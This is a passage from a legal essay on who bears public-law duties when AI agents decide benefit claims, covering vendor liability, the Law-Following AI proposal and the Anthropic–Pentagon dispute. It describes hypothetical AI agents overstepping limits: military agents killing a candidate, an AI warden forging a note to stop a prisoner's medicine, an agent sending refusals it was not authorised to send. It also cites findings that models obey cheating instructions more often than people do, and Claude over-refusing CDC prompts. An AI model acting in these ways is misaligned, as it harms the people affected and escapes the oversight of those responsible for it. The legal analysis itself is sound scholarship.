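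Good evidence supports Premise 1. Houston's school district rated its teachers with a private company's secret formula, and Crawford and Schultz report that no district employee could explain the results. In a dispute over disability care in Arkansas, the state knew little about how the software worked or what caused its mistakes. A court could order Arkansas to stop using the software, but could not order a company outside the lawsuit to fix it.

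The legal step from 3 to 4 is harder. The prisoner in *West* could not see another doctor, and Crawford and Schultz infer that a function is "exclusive" when the person affected cannot get the service elsewhere. This would bring the doctrine much closer to the argument from lack of exit, but it doesn't fit *Jackson*, where the customer had no good alternative and still lost. A better reading of *West* is that the state had a constitutional duty to this prisoner and could not escape that duty by hiring someone else to perform it. That reading covers benefits hearings, which the state owes once it has given people a legal right to the money, but it doesn't make everyone who writes software for a benefits office a state actor.

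A different problem with the compulsion test is that it is harder to meet when the state dictates less of a system's design. An AI agent that works out for itself what counts as income is following fewer of the state's choices, so a claim based on compulsion gets weaker just when the agency understands its own decisions less. Crawford and Schultz accept that the test may not cover sentencing software if the judge is free to ignore the score.

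They also exempt general-purpose software, including general-purpose AI. The exemption mattered little in 2019, when most of the systems they discuss were built for one kind of decision. Many agents now run on general language models that the same developer sells to banks and schools. On their account, a contractor that configures such a model to judge hardship claims might be a state actor, but the model's developer probably would not be. This seems right when the developer has no part in setting up the city's system, but it is less clear when the developer's engineers help the city write the agent's instructions and test its refusals.

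### Michigan's contractors

The best test of the proposal so far is the litigation over MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment system behind the false fraud accusations. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants sued officials and three contractors. FAST Enterprises supplied the main software, SAS Institute supplied fraud detection, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project.

In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan allowed the constitutional claims against all three companies to proceed. SAS had argued that it only sold software to the state, but the judge pointed to its contract, which made SAS responsible for testing the system, tuning it and repairing defects under the direction of state managers. He dismissed the claims against the companies' individual employees because the complaint did not state what each of them had done. He also dismissed the claims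 against the companies under Michigan's ordinary injury law. Crawford and Schultz note that this left the Constitution as the claimants' only basis for suing the companies.

FAST and CSG raised the point again after both sides had exchanged evidence, and lost again. In his 2022 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*, the judge relied on entwinement, noting that the contractors' staff worked beside state employees, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. CSG argued that the agency alone had chosen the rules MiDAS applied, and that its role was procedural. The judge thought CSG and the agency had worked too closely for that to matter.

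His treatment of public functions is less convincing. He wrote that the public function category "plays no role here", because appeals judges confine it to things like elections and company towns. But he then said that running unemployment benefits is a power traditionally reserved to the state, and counted that in favour of state action. It's hard to see how both can be right. The ruling therefore rests mostly on the facts about offices and email addresses, which are an odd basis for a company's constitutional duties. A vendor that hosts an agent on its own servers, sends nobody to the agency and answers support tickets from another state would look much less entwined, even though its software might decide far more.

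The claims did not quickly produce a finding against any vendor. SAS was no longer a defendant by 2022. In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted two agency supervisors immunity in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) and noted that claims against two private defendants "remain pending". By then the case was six years old, the judge had refused to let it proceed as a class action, and four individual claimants were left. *Cahoo* is good evidence that a vendor can be a state actor, but it doesn't show that treating vendors this way gets people compensated.

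The same appeals court had shown the limits of the doctrine a few months earlier. The jam maker Smucker's sold food to the federal government and, under a federal order for contractors, required its employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Employees who had sought religious exemptions sued. According to Bradley's *Smucker's Out of a Jam* (2023), the court held that a contract and compliance with a federal rule did not make the company a government actor, since "making jam is simply not a government function". By contrast, a company that judges benefit claims is at least doing work that the agency would otherwise have to do itself.

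### Britain and the Council of Europe

The UK's Human Rights Act 1998 binds public authorities, and private bodies when they perform "functions of a public nature", unless the particular act is private. The function need not be one that only governments have performed, so the test looks much broader than the American rule. The House of Lords read it narrowly in *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007). The city had placed an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease in a private care home and paid most of the fees. After a quarrel with her family, the company that ran the home tried to make her leave. The Lords held by three to two that the Act did not bind the company. The majority treated the council's arranging of care as a public function, but not the company's provision of it for profit. Lord Bingham and Baroness Hale, dissenting, gave more weight to the state's responsibility for people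 who cannot look after themselves.

Parliament reversed the result for publicly arranged care home places the next year. The majority's reasoning still applies to other services, but it may help people whose claims a vendor's agent refuses. The majority distinguished the council's functions from the company's, and deciding who qualifies for public help is one of the council's. Even under *YL*, a company whose agent made that decision for the city would probably be performing a public function, while one that only rented the city computing power would not.

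The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Governments that join must apply its obligations to AI used by public authorities and by "private actors acting on their behalf". The treaty's explanatory report treats companies working under a contract with a public authority as acting on its behalf. Governments must also address the risks of other private AI, either by applying the same obligations or by taking other suitable measures.

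Under the treaty, then, a contract is enough to make a vendor count as acting for the government, though it was not enough for the staff in *Rendell-Baker*. A claimant also does not have to prove who had which email address. But the treaty binds only governments, so a tenant refused by a vendor's agent cannot sue the vendor under it. She would need a national statute that turns the treaty's general promises into a claim she could bring.

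### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its traditional version has rarely required doctors to get permission before treating someone. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has added a check in six states on more than a dozen services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. Private companies do the checking, and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, invited them to use AI.

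GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, describes how a company reviews certain Medicare claims. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, either from the company or through the contractor that normally pays Medicare's bills in that area. The contractor will generally pay if the company approves and will deny the claim if it does not. A doctor can also treat the patient first and bill afterwards, but the company reviews the claim before payment and the contractor follows its decision. Patients and doctors keep the usual right to appeal.

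The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, whereas the regular contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes this rewards getting each decision right the first time, not refusals, and CMS can cut the companies' pay or remove them if it finds problems. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, adds that a clinician must review every denial and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. These are real safeguards, but the loss of payment works as one only when somebody appeals, and patients who are old and in pain may go without the injection instead.

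The first months went badly in several states. On February 6, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Doctors in Washington state sometimes received blank or incomplete letters. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials and reports of patient harm. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes much of this kind of automation. Hanson is more careful about the official letters, which show regulators pressing the companies but not how individual patients fared. In April, Washington hospitals reported waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures they once completed in about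 two weeks.

The letters became public because the EFF sued CMS for records in March (EFF 2026). That lawsuit concerns access to documents, so it won't settle whether the companies have constitutional duties. In May GAO concluded that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. WISeR has kept running under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11, 2026, and CMS plans to continue the pilot until the end of 2031.

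The companies could argue under *Blum* that these refusals are not the government's, since their clinicians also make judgments about medical need. But the nursing home doctors in *Blum* were deciding what care a patient should have, by the standards of their profession. The WISeR companies apply Medicare's own coverage rules, and their answer determines whether Medicare pays. *American Manufacturers v. Sullivan* (1999) is a closer precedent for them. The Court found no state action when private insurers in Pennsylvania withheld payment for injured workers' treatment while private reviewers checked whether it was necessary. But those insurers were making decisions about their own money, while the WISeR companies make decisions about the government's.

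In *Grijalva v. Shalala* (1998), an appeals court held that refusals by private Medicare plans were government action, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the court to reconsider in light of *Sullivan*, so the law is not settled. Still, it would be strange for Medicare to refuse to pay a bill and then deny making the decision. Hanson quotes GAO's view that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

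*Schweiker v. McClure* (1982) supports treating the refusals as Medicare's. At the time, private insurers handled many Medicare claims and appointed the hearing officers who made the final decision in some disputes. Patients argued that these officers would favour the insurers. The Supreme Court applied the Constitution's guarantee of due process to the hearings, even though private employees ran them, and unanimously found them fair. One main reason was that the insurers paid claims with federal money and had no financial stake in refusing them.

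WISeR's companies do have such a stake, so they can't rely on that reason. They can instead argue that they make the first decision and others hear the appeal, whereas no one reviewed the hearing officers' decisions in *McClure*. A court might well accept this if appeals are quick and patients use them. If few patients appeal, the first decision will usually be final, and it will come from a company with a financial stake in it.

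### When government is an employer or a buyer

A government's full set of duties doesn't apply to everything it does. When a city hires staff or orders paper, its conduct is still state action, but its duties are lighter. The usual explanation is that employers and customers have to make many personal judgments that would be impossible to defend one by one.

The Supreme Court drew this line for equal treatment in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). Anup Engquist lost her state job and persuaded a jury that her superiors had singled her out for no good reason. In 2000, the Court had let a homeowner bring that kind of claim against a village that demanded a much wider strip of her land than it took from her neighbours before it would connect her water. But in Engquist's case, six of the nine justices refused to extend the claim to public employees. They reasoned that a government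 has far more leeway in managing its own workforce than in regulating citizens, and that treating employees differently is part of managing them.

The government has similar freedom when it buys. The Court wrote in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private business, may choose its suppliers and set its terms. Within months of the *Engquist* decision, an appeals court applied it to contractors. Statutes often limit this freedom, for example by requiring open bidding.

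Even when its duties are lighter, a public employer may not discriminate by race, and it must usually hear an employee before firing her if the law protects her job. The Houston teachers relied on this kind of protection when they challenged their secret scores, and in 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go ahead. So the purpose of an AI agent's task matters as well as who owns the agent. The city's agent can probably reject a stationer's quote without explanation, but it probably has to explain why it rejects a hardship claim.

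### Three agents in the tenant's case

When the city runs the agent itself, a court needs none of the four tests to attribute the refusal to the city, because the city is the government. The question is harder when the agent exceeds its instructions, for example by sending a refusal to the tenant when the city had told it only to draft refusals for a caseworker. In *Monroe v. Pape* (1961), Chicago police officers had ransacked a family's home in breach of Illinois law. The Supreme Court held that they had still acted under color of law because they misused power that the state had given them. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the Court had to separate a city manager's official Facebook posts from his private ones. It required an official to have actual authority for the conduct in question and to be purporting to use it.

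The agent's refusal is an act of the city, though it may be invalid because nobody with the power to refuse her made it. A lawyer for the city could cite *Lindke* and argue that the agent had no authority to refuse anyone, but this seems a poor defence. Unlike a city manager, who can act as a private citizen in the evening, the agent has no private capacity in which it could have sent the letter. The city gave it the case files and the means to send mail.

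The second agent belongs to the charity that the city pays to hand out public money. The tenant's American lawyer would find it hard to attribute the refusal to the city. Charities have helped poor people for centuries, so the function isn't exclusive to government, and under *Rendell-Baker* the city's funding isn't enough to make the refusal the city's act. The outcome would probably depend on the terms of the arrangement. If the city writes the eligibility rules and treats the charity's refusal as the final answer to a claim on public funds, the refusal looks like the city's own. If the city makes a grant and lets the charity help whomever it likes, the charity looks more like the nursing homes in *Blum*.

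This distinction is reasonable, because in the first arrangement the refusal changes what the city owes her. But a council that wants fewer legal duties can replace its rules with a vague grant agreement, which would give the charity's agent more discretion over her claim and put fewer constitutional limits on that discretion. The Council of Europe's treaty is better on this point, at least as written, because the charity would be working under contract with a public authority in either case.

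The third agent is one the tenant uses to fill in the form and argue that her deposit was a loan. It meets none of the tests, so it may present only her side and ignore her neighbour's stronger claim. The law of fraud, which applies to everyone, still bars it from lying for her. If the city's agent negotiates with hers, the city still owes its duties to the tenant.

The answer is less clear if the city gives the tenant that agent for free. In *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a public defender, a lawyer the government pays to represent people accused of crimes, doesn't act under color of law when she represents a client, because her job is to serve the client against the state. By the same reasoning, a claims assistant might be private if it works only for the tenant, keeps what she says confidential and helps her challenge the city. Most government assistants are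 unlikely to meet that description. An assistant on the city's website that tells her she doesn't qualify, or passes what she types to the fraud team, is working for the city.

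## Who bears the duty: the state, the official or the agent

Once a refusal counts as the city's, the city, its officials or, on a newer view, the agent itself must still answer for it. A simple parity argument shows why the answer can't be nobody:

1. Public-law duties attach to the use of public power, whoever uses it.
2. An AI agent can now use public power, for example by refusing a claim and closing the file.
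3. Replacing an official with an agent therefore doesn't remove the duties.

Premise 1 fits most of administrative law. The city owed the tenant a chance to explain her deposit whichever clerk opened her file. Some duties, such as those in an official's oath, do belong to a particular person and may disappear along with that person. The tenant is no worse off if a critic denies premise 2 and insists that the city uses the power while the agent only carries out the work. The city is then using public power every time the agent refuses someone, so premise 1 applies to the city.

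The argument shows that someone owes the tenant a hearing, but not who, which matters if the tenant doesn't get one. A legal system could place the duty on the city, the director of welfare, the agent, or all three. If the city has the duty, a court can cancel the refusal, and taxpayers pay any damages. If the director has a duty of her own, she may have to pay damages or lose her job. If the agent has one, somebody must build it to comply, and a regulator can test it before it handles any claims.

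### The agent as a tool

On the traditional view, only people and institutions owe duties, and an AI agent is equipment, like a city van. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson defend a careful version of this view in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025). They start from the sociologist Max Weber's picture of bureaucracy, in which each decision belongs to an office and whoever holds the office answers to someone above. Software can break this chain of responsibility if people treat it either as a moral subject that made the decision itself or as a tool so neutral that nobody needs to answer for its results. Schmitz and Bryson call the outcome an "ethics sink", in which responsibility is lost, and they attribute it to how the software and the office are designed.

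They would let an office use AI on three conditions. Humans must be clearly accountable for the system, staff must be able to verify that it works correctly, and it must not weaken the office's ability to carry out legislation faithfully and govern stably. In the tenant's city, a named official would answer for the agent's refusals and could see from the logs that it had counted the tenant's deposit as income.

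This has a practical advantage, because a duty on the agent alone would do little for the tenant. An agent has no savings to pay damages from and no career to lose. But an official who answers for 3,000 refusals a week can't verify most of them. She may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled.

The tool view also gives little guidance when the official is at fault. A clerk whose boss tells her to throw away every application from one housing estate can refuse or warn a journalist, but an agent that is only a tool should presumably obey.

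### Agents with duties of their own

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should impose duties on AI agents directly. They would make an agent a "legal actor", an entity that the law treats as able to act and as having duties, whether or not it has rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the other direction, since small children have many rights and very few duties. An agent could therefore have a duty not to forge documents but no right to own property.

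*Law-Following AI* argues that the law can place duties on AI agents because they can read the law, work out what it requires and change their behaviour to match. It answers the objection that an agent is a tool by comparing it to a knife. People blame the stabber, not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, the paper considers it perfectly reasonable to require the knife to do so.

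That's a good answer, but if a knife lacked the mechanism, we would fine the manufacturer who left it out, not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues largely accept this, because they want developers and users to be responsible for ensuring that agents follow the law. In practice, then, the agent's duty is a standard that people must build the agent to meet. This makes the disagreement with Schmitz and Bryson smaller than it looks, although Schmitz and Bryson would probably object to calling software an actor.

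The proposal is mainly aimed at what O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen". A henchman is loyal to its principal, the person or body it works for, and obeys the law only when breaking it would get the principal into trouble, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being caught. A law-following agent is also loyal but refuses to break the law for its principal, even when nobody would find out. It need not obey every law perfectly. Constitutional law, criminal law and basic injury law matter most, and the agent may sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal.

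They think the case is strongest for government, for several reasons:

- Government agents could have unusual powers, such as starting prosecutions, reading tax records or giving orders to soldiers.
- Legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from paying for the harm they do, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak safeguard.
- Human officials fear prosecution and personal lawsuits, and an agent has no such fear.
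- Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.

They illustrate the last point with a president in a tight race for re-election who orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human team might have refused the order or told someone about it.

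The point about cooperation seems stronger than the one about fear of lawsuits, because American officials rarely pay damages themselves. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that officers paid only 0.02% of the money that people won in civil rights cases against the police forces she studied. Replacing an officer with software therefore removes less of a financial deterrent than one might expect, but it does remove a person who could refuse.

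O'Keefe and colleagues would bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless somebody first demonstrates that they rigorously follow the law, much as a criminal record disqualifies people from some jobs now. But the officials most likely to want agents that will break the law for them also buy the software. The proposal could work if a court or an independent body judges the demonstration, but it would achieve much less if the agency that wants the agent also certifies it.

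### The AI warden

*Law-Following AI* illustrates the immunity problem most clearly with a state prisoner who will suffer permanent damage to his eyesight unless he takes medicine every day for a month. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden makes an example of him by forging a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer can't call back until the next day, when it is too late to prevent the damage.

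If the warden is human, the prisoner can probably get compensation. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a state like Alabama, whose immunity from lawsuits a court there called "almost invincible", so he can't sue the state. But he can sue the warden personally under section 1983. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. It wouldn't protect this warden, because in *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976) the Supreme Court had already said that intentionally interfering with prescribed treatment can violate the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. The state would probably pay the damages on her behalf.

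Now suppose that an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note, and the prisoner suffers the same injury. Section 1983 allows claims only against a "person", and the agent isn't one. The pharmacist believed the note, and an honest mistake usually isn't cruel punishment. Nobody is liable to the prisoner, so the state has no damages to cover.

Most of these steps hold up. American law doesn't treat software as a person, and making it one wouldn't be enough, since the agent has no money. Payment is slightly less certain for a human official than the example implies, because some states don't promise to cover malicious acts, though Schwartz found that governments often pay anyway.

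The conclusion that nobody else is left overlooks whoever put the agent in charge. Suppose the prisoner sues the state's prison commissioner. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a supervisor isn't liable just because a subordinate broke the law, so the prisoner would have to prove the commissioner's own misconduct. *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994) requires proof that an official knew of a serious risk to a prisoner and disregarded it. If the agent had forged notes during its trial period and the commissioner kept it running, the prisoner might well win. If this was the first forgery, he would probably lose, and the commissioner could also argue that no court had clearly established that deploying such an agent was unlawful. So a human supervisor is a possible defendant, but the first victim of each new kind of failure would often get nothing.

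The vendor could also be a defendant if it counts as a state actor, as the Michigan contractors did. It might not have qualified immunity either, since the Supreme Court denied it to guards at a privately run prison in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997).

The prisoner would also be better placed to sue if held in a county jail. Cities and counties are "persons" under section 1983 and have no qualified immunity, but they are liable only for their own policies and customs. A claimant may find it easier to prove a policy when one agent treated every file alike than when forty clerks each did something slightly different. That could help the tenant if she had a legal right to the payment.

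The same gap may exist at the federal level. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for injuries that an "employee of the Government" caused through negligence or other wrongdoing. An AI agent isn't an employee, so the claimant would need to trace the injury to a human employee's wrongdoing. Britain's Human Rights Act avoids much of this problem because a victim sues the public authority itself, and a court can award damages without identifying an official who is personally liable.

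The gap therefore comes mostly from an American system in which people sue officials because they can't sue the state. The simplest fix would be a statute that makes the government pay damages whenever its agent does something that would be a violation if an official did it. Law-following design makes the forgery less likely, which the prisoner would surely prefer to damages, but it doesn't compensate him if the design fails. The idea of a legal actor could still be useful in such a statute, because a court would need some way to describe the agent's act as a violation.

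### Can software obey the law?

Many legal wrongs depend on what a person knew or intended, and critics object that software doesn't know or intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts can't see into human minds either, so they infer intent from outward evidence. For an agent, that evidence could include its instructions, the information it received and the reasoning it wrote down. They also suggest leaving out the mental element, because an agent that never makes false statements to get someone's property will not commit fraud, whatever its mental state.

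The second reply is enough for someone designing an agent, but it doesn't help the prisoner. He has to prove deliberate indifference to win his case, and an agent's written reasoning, like its explanations, is uncertain evidence. Most of the city's duties to the tenant don't depend on anyone's state of mind. If she had no chance to answer the point about her deposit, the procedure was unfair even if nobody meant it to be.

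Language models can read a statute as it stands, which mostly answers an older objection that law is too open-textured for computers because programmers can't translate words like "reasonable" into code. *Law-Following AI* cites results for GPT-4, a 2023 model that applied legal rules correctly in 82.2% of test cases but recalled the rules correctly in only 59.2%. Newer models are far more capable. However, better reading doesn't settle what "reasonable" means when judges disagree.

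An agent will therefore sometimes misjudge the law and obey an unlawful order or refuse a lawful one. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to consult human lawyers in hard cases. Under the law of war, soldiers are generally expected to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, but not to resolve every doubtful point. An agent could use a similar threshold, refusing in clear cases and passing doubtful ones to a person. A mistaken pause in a welfare office might delay the tenant's case by a few days, while one in a missile defence system could lead to deaths, so the threshold for refusing should probably depend on the job.

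The last worry is that people will blame the agent if it has duties. Schmitz and Bryson's ethics sink is a version of this. O'Keefe and colleagues deny that they want to relieve anyone of responsibility, and argue that without duties for agents, people could create powerful new actors that have no obligations at all. This is reasonable in principle, but in practice a director of welfare will be tempted to tell a council meeting that the agent broke the rules and the vendor is looking into it. A statute could remove the temptation by providing that an agent's breach is never a defence for the city or its officials.

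### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If agents should refuse some orders, someone has to decide which ones. The most prominent dispute about this is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. It began over contract terms, not over anything a model did.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused.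 On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon's main argument was about who should be in charge. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces. A memo by his under secretary, Emil Michael, raised the technical concern that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Michael also said that Anthropic had expected officials to phone for permission when they needed an exception.

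Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Those two restrictions have different justifications. The one on autonomous weapons is like a manufacturer's warning that a ladder won't hold a certain weight, which the manufacturer is well placed to know. The one on surveillance depends partly on a judgment that the law permits too much, so the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives is stronger there. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise think law is a more legitimate limit on agents than a developer's own values, because elected legislatures make it. But private permissibility protects Anthropic, because a company may decline to sell its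 product for a purpose it dislikes, and the government may then buy from someone else.

Anthropic's lawsuits challenge what the government did beyond buying from another supplier. The company brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In its August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) ruled for Anthropic on most of the company's claims. Judge Rita Lin held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it the procedure it was due before the designation. She also held that the designation was arbitrary and exceeded the statute. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it.

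In September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes its reasoning that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, had given it a contract worth up to $200 million, and had acted only when the company turned down the new term. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the statute didn't authorise the designation.

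The timeline is good evidence that the contract term mattered, but weaker evidence that speech didn't, since Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The rulings can formally stand together, and MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government has told the appeals court the two designations are "distinct agency actions". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, criticises the appeals ruling for widening what can count as a supply-chain risk.

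On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 20 Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

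Neither court decided what an agent may refuse. Both accepted that the Pentagon can stop buying Claude. Judge Lin found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Refusals that a developer trains into a model are a bigger challenge to military control, because they stay in the model after delivery. At the May hearing, Judge Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A law-following agent is supposed to refuse when the government wants something illegal.

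An "all lawful uses" clause is compatible with such an agent in principle, because the agent would refuse only unlawful uses. But the agent and the Pentagon may disagree about what is lawful. An agent that had to judge Hegseth's designation in February would have found no settled answer, and two federal courts later reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

This suggests that neither the vendor nor the agency should have the final say, since a vendor could make public policy through its training methods and an agency could remove the refusals that constrain it. A legislature could instead list the laws that a government agent must never help to break, require the agent to send doubtful orders to someone outside the chain of command, and let courts settle disagreements. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI took a small step in this direction. As *Law-Following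 AI* notes, it would have had developers consider "lawlessness" among the model tendencies that might create serious risks.

### What developers tell their models to refuse

Without such a list, much depends on developers' documents about how their models should behave. By early 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec required its models to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions themselves. Later that year, OpenAI added that a model should not take it upon itself to enforce the law, for example by reporting people on its own initiative. Under these rules, an agent should decline an official's unlawful order but shouldn't report it to the police.

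In its new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Its reasoning resembles the argument about cooperation, since it notes that people seizing power have historically needed many others to help them. But Anthropic also lets Claude consider what checks and balances are meant to prevent, even when current law doesn't require them. The Pentagon's objection to the contract would apply more strongly to this. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it, so it is unclear how much of it applies to models for the military.

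Written rules are also weak evidence of how models behave. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's models actually followed the law. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, compared models with people acting for somebody else in two tasks: reporting dice rolls and declaring income for tax. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models complied much more often than the people. Those models are now old, and cheating in an experiment is quite different from obeying an unlawful government order, but the result fits the worry about henchmen.

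The opposite error occurred in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that anyone there thought the limits were malicious or even careless.

Developers' rules deal most clearly with dramatic abuses, and the tenant's problem is more ordinary. Suppose the director of welfare tells the city's agent to refuse every applicant with an unexplained deposit and to leave the reason out of the letter. Because this looks like routine office policy, an agent that refuses to help with a coup might still send her the one-line letter, unless someone has built it to recognise that the city owes her a hearing.

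## Due process: notice and a hearing

How much of a hearing the city owes the tenant depends on where she lives and what she could lose. American courts have answered this in the most detail, mainly in two Supreme Court cases about people whose benefits had stopped.

### Goldberg and Mathews

In the late 1960s New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after seven days' notice and a chance to reply in writing, and the family could have a full hearing only afterward. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that a hearing had to come first. People on welfare have little else to live on, so someone who loses her payments by error may go hungry before anyone corrects the mistake. She would also struggle to fight the decision while looking for food and rent money.

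The Court required the city to tell recipients why it wanted to stop their payments, early enough for them to prepare for a hearing. At the hearing, they could speak in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer at their own expense. Someone who had not made the original decision then had to decide the case on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons. A written reply was not enough, because many recipients couldn't write well and a caseworker would be summarising their side of the story. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage in which Justice Brennan wrote that public assistance "is not mere charity".

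*Goldberg* covers people who have a legal right to the money. The Court explained in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that hoping for a benefit is not enough. The tenant asked for a one-off payment that the city had discretion to refuse, so an American court might well find that the Constitution gave her no right to a hearing. English law has no such threshold, though it usually gives a first-time applicant less procedural protection than someone who is losing an existing benefit. *Goldberg* would cover the tenant if she already received a monthly rent benefit that a statute guaranteed to everyone who qualified, and the agent stopped it because of the deposit.

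Six years later the Court was less generous. A state agency sent George Eldridge, who was receiving disability benefits, a questionnaire about his health. It then told him that it thought he had recovered and invited him to respond in writing. He did, but the payments stopped, and he could have a hearing only afterwards. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court upheld this procedure by six votes to two. It said that judges should weigh three factors:

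1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

The majority thought Eldridge had less at stake than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits don't depend on being poor. They also thought medical reports settle most disability cases, so talking with the claimant would add little. Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped and were sleeping in one bed.

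The second factor depends on the error rate, which the two sides disputed. Officials had reversed between 3.3% and 58.6% of decisions, depending on which cases were counted. The Court said that such statistics rarely settle whether a procedure is fair, and it decided the case without choosing a figure.

### A calculation with invented figures

The *Mathews* test works much like a cost-benefit calculation, though judges rarely put numbers into it. A hearing is worth holding if the reduction in the risk of error, multiplied by the loss from an error, is larger than the cost of the hearing.

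Suppose that 8% of the city's terminations are wrongful, that a hearing before an official cuts this to 2%, and that each hearing costs $150. If a wrongful termination costs the tenant $3,000, the expected gain from a hearing is 6% of $3,000, or $180, which exceeds its cost. If it costs her $2,000, the gain is $120, less than the hearing costs. The break-even loss is $2,500. These figures are invented, as is the last row of the table, in which an AI agent holds a much cheaper and less effective hearing.

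| Who holds the hearing | Wrongful terminations afterwards | Loss from each | Expected gain per case | Cost per case | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 2% | $3,000 | $180 | $150 | $30 |
| Official | 2% | $2,000 | $120 | $150 | −$30 |
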